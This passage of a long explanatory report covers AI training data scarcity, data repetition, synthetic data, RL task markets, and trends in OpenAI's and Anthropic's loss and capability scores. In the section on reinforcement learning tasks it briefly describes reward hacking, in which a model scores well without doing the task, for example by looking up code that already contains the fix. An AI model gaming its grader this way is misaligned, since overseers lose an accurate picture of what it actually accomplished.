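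Since 2024, the known datasets have grown more slowly than the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought that to 86 trillion in 2026. Kili Technology, a data company, puts the dataset for DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, at 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released more than a year later, was trained on 33 trillion, which is 2.2 times as many and about a twelfth of the estimated stock. However, DeepSeek trains with much less compute than the largest labs, which rarely publish the size of their datasets.

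The supply of human text is growing slowly. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Stanford, 2025) uses a growth rate of 3% a year for web text, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes Common Crawl's growth as roughly linear. Much of the new text is also machine-generated. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. DeepSeek filtered automatically generated pages out of V4's training data.

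Some developers are turning to print for text that is certain to be written by humans. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) relays a report that AI companies are buying books from before 2022, between 1,000 and 1 million at a time. If a book has 100,000 words, a million books contain about 125 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of V4-Pro's training data. Such purchases can improve a dataset's quality but add little to its size.

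The shortage is worse in most languages other than English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and that the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

### How much a repeated token is worth

In 2023 the first forecast seemed to imply that high-quality English text could run out within a year or so. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested the simplest remedy, training on the same text for several epochs, or passes. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than an identical model's after training once on 178 billion different tokens.

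They then replaced D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first epoch. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value is about 15. At that value, four epochs on the same text count as 3.7 epochs of new text, and sixteen count as 10.5. The text can never count as more than 16 times its size, however often it is repeated.

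The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition. In it, the value of a repeated token can fall to zero but never below, whereas a model trained on the same text too many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text, a problem called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and left most of them out of the fit. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports that loss began to rise when the same text was repeated too often.

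*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate overfitting penalty to the scaling law. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, so it doubles if the model is twice as large or there is half as much unique text. Even this form fits Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better than their own formula does.

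The two laws lead to different training choices. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs slightly faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain budget, developers should train a larger model for fewer epochs. They tested this by using each law to choose a model for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then training both models. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

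| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, September 2026) explains much of the disagreement over how many epochs are safe. It compared each repeated run with one epoch on the same text and with an equally long run on new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a new one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This is 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300.

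When the amount of unique text stayed fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs hardly changed. A developer that has used all the good text on the web has a fixed supply, so the familiar advice that training for four epochs works almost as well as using new text may be too optimistic for much larger models.

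These results slightly reduce the estimated stock. After 5.5 epochs, with repeated tokens worth half as much as new ones, text counts as 1 + 4.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 times its size, near the bottom of the range that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The effective stock would be about 330 trillion tokens rather than 400 trillion, and would run out only three months sooner. The main measurements come from models with at most 361 million parameters, so nobody knows whether the same numbers hold for models thousands of times larger.

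The order in which a developer repeats text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one part of the text several times before moving to the next raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the repeats out. This difference is much larger than most of the improvements in these studies.

Repeating data also seems to work differently after pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models trained to reason by imitating long worked solutions. For the same number of training steps, many epochs on a few examples could beat one epoch on many. Models have already learned the language and the facts by that stage, so they may gain less from variety.

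### Spending compute to save data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and the lowest loss was 3.75.

Their first improvement was much stronger weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, loss kept falling as models grew, towards a fitted limit of 3.43. The second improvement was ensembling, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. The estimated loss is 3.17 as both the number and the size of the models grow without limit. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that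 loss.

That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Stronger weight decay alone, in a single model of that size, gave the same benefit as 2.09 times as much text.

Saving text this way takes far more compute. By the Chinchilla rule, 200 million tokens suit a model with 10 million parameters, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. If each of the five models went through the text 16 times, as the researchers' rule for ensembles suggests, together they took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 11,000 times as much. If training compute grows 5 times a year, an increase that large takes almost six years. The half of the gain that comes from weight decay takes less compute and is more relevant to large labs.

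Kim and colleagues predict that the saving in text will persist with larger datasets, because the curves for their different recipes fall at almost the same rate. They measured those curves between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The web's 100 trillion usable tokens are about 60,000 times the upper end of that range.

Distillation can remove the need to run a whole ensemble. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on the text and on the output of eight such models, kept 83% of their advantage. The methods also worked for specialised text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical data averaged 40.6% across three tests, while a single model trained on all 73 billion averaged 39.2%. However, the single model used settings from an earlier paper, and changing one of them, the batch size, raised scores considerably in the 4-billion-token experiment.

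Several studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, gain more from repeated text than ordinary models do. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With stronger weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the advantage came from training the ordinary model with too little weight decay. Hiding some words while training an ordinary model still helped, by about as much as 1.3 times more text.

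### Producing new text

The stock of public human text is nearly fixed, and paying people to enlarge it would be extremely expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people writing full time would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Language models write far more cheaply. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year.

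Training on text written by models can cause model collapse, in which rare facts and unusual phrasing disappear over successive generations of models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and then writes 10,000 new documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37). A model trained only on those documents can't learn the fact, so it can't pass it on. The AI Downside recounts that Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in several types of model in a 2024 *Nature* paper.

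Keeping the original text in the training data can prevent this. Kim and colleagues trained a new model on 200 million real tokens plus text written by an earlier model of the same size. The new model clearly outperformed the earlier one and matched the loss of 3.43 that a single model approaches as it grows without limit. The generated text contained no new facts, so the gain must have come from learning more from the real text. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that this kind of training implicitly has an effect like combining several models.

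Developers can also have a model rephrase existing web pages, which *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes as an alternative to repeating them. The benefit seems to have limits. In a commentary on Stanford's AI Index, Data Stewards reports that mixing real and synthetic text speeds up pretraining but does not produce better models than good real text does, and that purely synthetic training works only in narrow or small-scale settings.

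Synthetic data works much better when a program can check it. A model can write a thousand attempted proofs or pieces of code, and the developer can keep only those that pass. The checker adds information the model did not have, namely which attempts were right. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems.

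### Other existing data

Computer code is the best-tested substitute for prose in training data. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training text could double the effective number of tokens, even on tests that used only natural language. They also found that filtering, which leaves less text to train on, mainly helps when the original text is noisy.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that images and video add the equivalent of 1,650 trillion text tokens to the 510 trillion on the indexed web. Even if all of that were as useful as text, demand growing by a factor of 2.2 a year would use up the addition in less than two years. There is far more scientific data, such as genome sequences, but it is unclear how much a language model would learn from it.

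Private messages and closed social networks would add a similar amount. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt developers could use most of this text, because doing so would seriously violate users' privacy, the text is often low in quality, and it is split among rival companies.

Licensed and commissioned data are small in volume but increasingly important. DeepSeek's V4 model card lists two sources of pretraining data, public and licensed. For later training, labs pay experts to write, solve and grade problems. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports rates as high as $400 an hour.

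Mercor, one of the largest companies that supply such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that came from developers of AI models. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

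### Tasks for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs tasks, each with an instruction and a grader that scores the model's attempts. It also needs environments where the model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a website. Developers cannot collect these from the web in large numbers, so someone has to build them.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare cases at $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Selling a task to only one lab raises its price four- or fivefold.

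Spending more money does not guarantee useful tasks. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. A model also learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail or all succeed, because training relies on the difference between successful and failed attempts. Buyers often want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Several interviewees considered quality control harder than finding experts, and one researcher complained of many useless environments built on buggy copies of websites.

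*AI 数据公司凶猛* (Huxiu, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test in which models fix real software bugs, and that 59% of the 138 tasks checked had serious problems. The article also reports that Chinese labs have begun to measure what each data purchase adds to a model and to drop suppliers of poor data. In China, recordings of people using software sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and full recordings of work tasks sell for around 10,000 yuan.

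The cost of compute gives labs a reason to pay for high-quality RL tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company sells such tasks, estimate in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that a model would soon write about 500,000 tokens per attempt and make 64 attempts at each task. At $15 per million tokens, training on a task once costs $480, and training on it five times costs $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad one wastes $2,400 of compute. Customers paid $15 per million tokens for Grok 4's output, so a lab's own cost is probably lower, but the argument holds as long as compute costs at least as much as the task.

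Labs still spend much less on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI's compute for research and development was likely to cost about $19 billion in 2026. At typical prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Training on them would take $1.2 billion to $12 billion of compute, at $2,400 per task, so a lab that bought many more tasks would also need more compute to use them.

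A limit on public text therefore need not stop progress, as long as labs can use money and compute to create tasks with reliable graders. This is easiest in mathematics and programming, and hardest where experts disagree about what a good answer is. More spending on tasks may not speed progress up, however. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that better environments will probably not push progress above its existing trend, because the trend already includes a steady stream of advances that seemed just as important at the time.

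## What records of model loss and capability show

Chip output, training compute and algorithmic efficiency have all grown by a large factor each year. Records of loss and capability show how much models improved as a result. Pretraining loss describes a base model, which has been through pretraining only, while capability scores describe the finished model. Improvement on the two measures sped up at different times. Capability began to rise faster in 2024, while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. In 2026 that loss began to fall much faster, while capability scores stayed on their existing trend.

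### Why loss should fall ever more slowly

In the scaling law, more compute can shrink only the part of the loss above E, the unavoidable minimum. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the developer divides the growth evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows 2.24 times a year. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, the loss from limited model size then falls each year to 76% of its previous value (2.24^−0.348), and the loss from limited data to 74% (2.24^−0.366). The loss above E therefore shrinks by about a quarter a year, so each year's reduction is smaller than the last. The table starts from Chinchilla.

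| Year | Training compute | Predicted loss | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1.974 | |
| 1 | 5× | 1.935 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 25× | 1.905 | 0.029 |
| 3 | 125× | 1.883 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 625× | 1.867 | 0.017 |

The general rule is approximately:

loss above E after t years = R₀ × e^(−ct), with c = 0.18 × ln g

R₀ is the starting value and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. Better methods raise g, but the loss still falls by a smaller amount each year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the loss above E shrinks by nearly 40% a year.

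For loss to start falling seven times as fast, c has to rise at least sevenfold. Because c is proportional to the logarithm of g, g has to rise to at least its seventh power. If effective compute had been doubling every year, it would have to start growing at least 128-fold each year.

### OpenAI's record of 13 base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He wants developers to use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards. He regards most other techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from learning to predict text.

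OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI uses private code because models trained on much of the internet have often seen the questions in public benchmarks, or close variants, so a higher score can come from memorization.

Raschka (2026) describes how to calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity, in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over the test text. If the model gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04. Calculating e^(−loss) converts the average loss back into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. The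 losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the record for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit. METR has since put the speedup at about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss would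 fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

The ratio is so high partly because OpenAI's earlier progress was so slow. The first fitted line falls by less than 0.09 in total, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The first months of the steep fall therefore only brought OpenAI back to the loss it had already reached with GPT-4.5.

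A rough calculation shows how much effective compute the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 represents. The result depends on the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code, which is unknown but must be below 0.68 if the company can reach Pachocki's range. The calculation also assumes that loss on this code falls with added compute as loss on web text does.

| Assumed unavoidable loss | Loss above it, from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model | Effective compute needed |
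|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 to 0.46 | 5× |
| 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.26 | 13× |
| 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.16 | 39× |
| 0.65 | 0.26 to 0.11 | 119× |

Spread over the three and a half years since GPT-4, even a 119-fold gain is only about 4 times a year, well below the 15 times a year that growing compute and better methods should have produced together. But nearly all of the gain came in the year after GPT-5.2, and for most of the assumed values, progress that year was about as fast as the trend or much faster. The total fall in loss is consistent with OpenAI either catching up after a lean period or entering a period of faster progress.

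### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own loss curve. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), led the 2020 paper on scaling laws. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has reservations about using it to set limits because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

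Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading of the Anthropic data, loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so the curves don't show which has the better base model.

Even so, the sharper bend in OpenAI's curve suggests that part of the cause was specific to that company. A discovery that spread through the whole industry should have bent both curves by similar amounts.

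### Explanations for the 2026 break

OpenAI may simply have resumed larger training runs after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) considers it common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its computing capacity kept growing during that time, so it had ample capacity for larger runs once it had solved its problems. About five or six months passed between the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, and GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that a very large run takes three to four months, so OpenAI could have scaled up several times if the runs overlapped. GPT-4.5 shows that a larger model can lower loss by a similar amount without the methods of 2026.

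Stored-up research could have added to the effect. According to gw, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Researchers may have found improvements steadily through 2024 and 2025, but these would appear in the loss record only when OpenAI trained a new base model. gw thinks this combination should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it. It explains the long flat stretch better than a theory about 2026 alone.

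Better data or methods found in 2026 could also lower loss. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes and data sets from different years and found that data accounted for most of the gain. But their data sets improved over six years, so data more plausibly explains steady progress than a sudden break. The mix of training data could change suddenly, however. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains, and more code in training would help most on a test made of code.

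Some people attribute the break to AI systems helping with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives this explanation some support at a different company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The loss records fit this explanation less well. Anthropic's loss bent less than OpenAI's, and Pachocki says an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027. AI help may still have contributed in 2026, especially by speeding up the engineering behind large runs.

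The break could also come partly from the test itself. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape. A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the results, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer fits 10% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text equally well has a 10% higher loss per token, so a loss of 0.91 becomes 1.00. Uncorrected, such a change would hide progress made in 2024, but it could not make loss fall in 2026.

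The choice of code is a more serious worry. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 kinds of English text and code, because a model's loss on one kind of text need not carry over to another. But Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the loss of open models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly. Open models may differ from OpenAI's in how much code they train on, but the correlation and the smaller bend in Anthropic's data together make it unlikely that the test set explains everything.

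Most of the evidence that would settle the matter is inside the companies:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs after a delay | Plotted against training compute, the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the older ones |
| Stored-up research | Internal records date the new methods to 2024 and 2025, and the fall slows once OpenAI has used them |
| Better data or methods | At equal compute, recipes first tested in 2026 beat those of late 2025 by far more than usual |
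| AI help with research | Useful discoveries per researcher rise as AI use rises, and loss keeps falling fast after the backlog is gone |
| Peculiarities of the test | The bend is much smaller on ordinary prose or on other companies' code |

Raschka has asked for the plot of loss against training compute, which would best narrow down the possible explanations. If the 2026 models' loss fell well below the old curve, larger training runs alone could not explain the break from the earlier trend.

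### Capability sped up with reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed, steady exponential growth in compute and efficiency should make them rise in a straight line over time. Capability has instead followed two straight lines. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

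METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people took to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon used to double every 7 months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. In more recent models, it has doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly 10-fold a year.

The estimated size of the change depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis searched for the date of the break instead of separating models by type. It found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024 and that time horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

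Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more carefully in April 2026. It fitted eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date, and judged each by how well it predicted scores it had not yet seen:

1. Fit the curve to the models released up to some date.
2. Predict the scores of models released in the following six months and record the error.
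3. Add the next model to the data and repeat.

A curve that bends too readily would do badly in this comparison, even if it matched past data perfectly. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these measures, two separate straight lines did best, with a jump when reasoning models arrived and growth two to three times as fast afterwards. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data cannot distinguish a single speed-up from steady acceleration, even though the two lead to very different forecasts.

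The fourth measure was an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted it best, so it showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which would explain the result. However, the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend.

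The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. METR's latest tests suggest that the gains are narrower than the scores imply. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its time horizon suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

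*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the faster growth came from reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, which would make it temporary. Once the two are equal, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. The post argued that if the catch-up ended soon, its only effect would be to bring the older trend forward by less than a year.

The faster trend has lasted longer than that. From September 2024 to June 2026, ECI grew by 14 points a year instead of 6, which added about 14 extra points, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. The theory could still be right about the cause, since developers can also improve their tasks and methods for reinforcement learning, but the effect was larger than a brief catch-up would have produced.

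### Similar loss, different capability

GPT-4o and o3 show how much reinforcement learning can add. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their pretraining losses were roughly the same, but puts their capability scores at 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so cannot show up in a base model's loss. Epoch AI's scores differ slightly from Lorica's, and they show the same pattern in other pairs of OpenAI models with similar losses:

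| Models with similar loss | ECI | Difference | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 128.8 and 147.1 | 18 points | 11 months |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126.2 and 153.3 | 27 points | 33 months |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 137.6 and 158.7 | 21 points | 14 months |

At 6 points a year, the 18-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have taken three years. The models in each pair differ in more than reinforcement learning, because OpenAI also changed the data and methods it used after pretraining and let models write more before answering.

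Ivanov predicted the ECI of 19 open reasoning models from their release date and the loss of their base model. The models had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so they would have improved about half as fast with no improvement in loss. Distillation from stronger closed models may have made it easier for these developers to gain capability without lowering loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading labs.

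Loss is still a good guide to capability among models with similar later training. Du (2024) found that loss predicted scores on 12 benchmarks regardless of a model's size or amount of data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of these tasks. A small fall in loss can therefore bring a new ability if it crosses the threshold, but may otherwise change little that users notice.

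This makes the 2026 record harder to understand. If lower loss makes models more capable, the break in OpenAI's loss should have produced a break in capability too. Techkoll reports that METR found none at the corresponding time in ECI or in its own index, MCI. Epoch AI's scores also show no break. The highest score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year.

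METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a note on 5 December. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can score higher on benchmarks even if its base model predicts text no better than before. Both indexes let models write as much as they need, so scores reflect this skill as well as better prediction. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

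On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mainly because its models learned to use more output, and in 2026 better base models contributed more. Scores could rise steadily through this change only if gains from longer reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining improved. That timing need not be a coincidence, since it would result if a lab moved staff and compute from one kind of training to the other. But METR presents this as a possible explanation, in a note, and says its notes are less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

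Researchers could test this explanation by giving old and new models the same limited number of output tokens. If it is right, scores under that limit should rise slowly in 2024 and 2025 and faster in 2026. The WeirdML result loosely fits the first half of this prediction because it showed no acceleration when models had few attempts, though the benchmark limits submissions, not tokens.

### Different labs, different dates

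The line of best scores switches from lab to lab, so a break in it can come from a single company. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, argues that the 2024 acceleration happened only at OpenAI, whose models then led for a while. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. Neither company sped up twice. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check:

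| Lab | First and last model | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2023 to May 2024 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2 |
| OpenAI, December 2024 to April 2026 | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 14 |
| Anthropic, February 2024 to September 2025 | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 to June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22 |

These rates exclude the jump of about 14 points between GPT-4o and o1. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress accelerated because it got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Many people instead attribute the acceleration to AI agents helping with research, although nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's similar change in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

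The later break is also less certain than it appears in the table. If the data end with Claude Opus 4.8, released less than two weeks before Fable 5, Anthropic's latest rate falls from 22 points a year to 16, so much of the apparent acceleration depends on one model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, looked at METR's graph of Anthropic models, which includes some unreleased ones. METR rejects the idea that the graph shows only a jump. dprkay found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data quite well.

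A delayed gain from reinforcement learning should fade as Anthropic uses up the easiest improvements, while real help from AI agents should grow as the agents improve. A few more releases from each lab would help to tell the two apart, especially if the labs published how much compute they spent on reinforcement learning.

### How far to trust the scales

Units on a capability scale are partly a matter of convention. On ECI, each additional point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, but going from 130 to 140 may not be as large an improvement in practice as going from 150 to 160. Stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight line into an accelerating curve, so even if scores rose "more than twice as fast", usefulness may not have.

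Time horizons are measured in human working time, but equal multiples are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so a small gain in ability within that range produces a large gain in time horizon. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

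Estimates for individual models are also imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* cites a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference equal to a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 3.5 months.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time would be wrong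 if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once the models reach the top score, so the upper end of the scale comes to depend on a few hard tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are becoming harder to measure. Longer tasks leave some room for scores to rise, but they are expensive to create, and few people have the skill and time to complete them for comparison.

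## Models and forecasts that combine the trends

If training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 59% of that growth (ln 5 / ln 15 = 1.609 / 2.708) and efficiency for 41%.

Forecasting capability also requires knowing how much scores rise with effective compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. If effective compute grows 15 times a year, scores should therefore rise by 6.5 × ln 15, or about 18 points a year. The best scores have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, while the best scores among models without reasoning have risen only 6 points a year. The prediction is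 fairly close for the best models, but partly by luck, because many of them used much less training compute than the 5-times trend implies and reasoning made up some of the difference.

### What goes wrong when compute and efficiency are linked

Multiplying the two rates describes past growth correctly even if one depends on the other. But if they are linked, a forecast that changes one rate without adjusting the other can be wrong.

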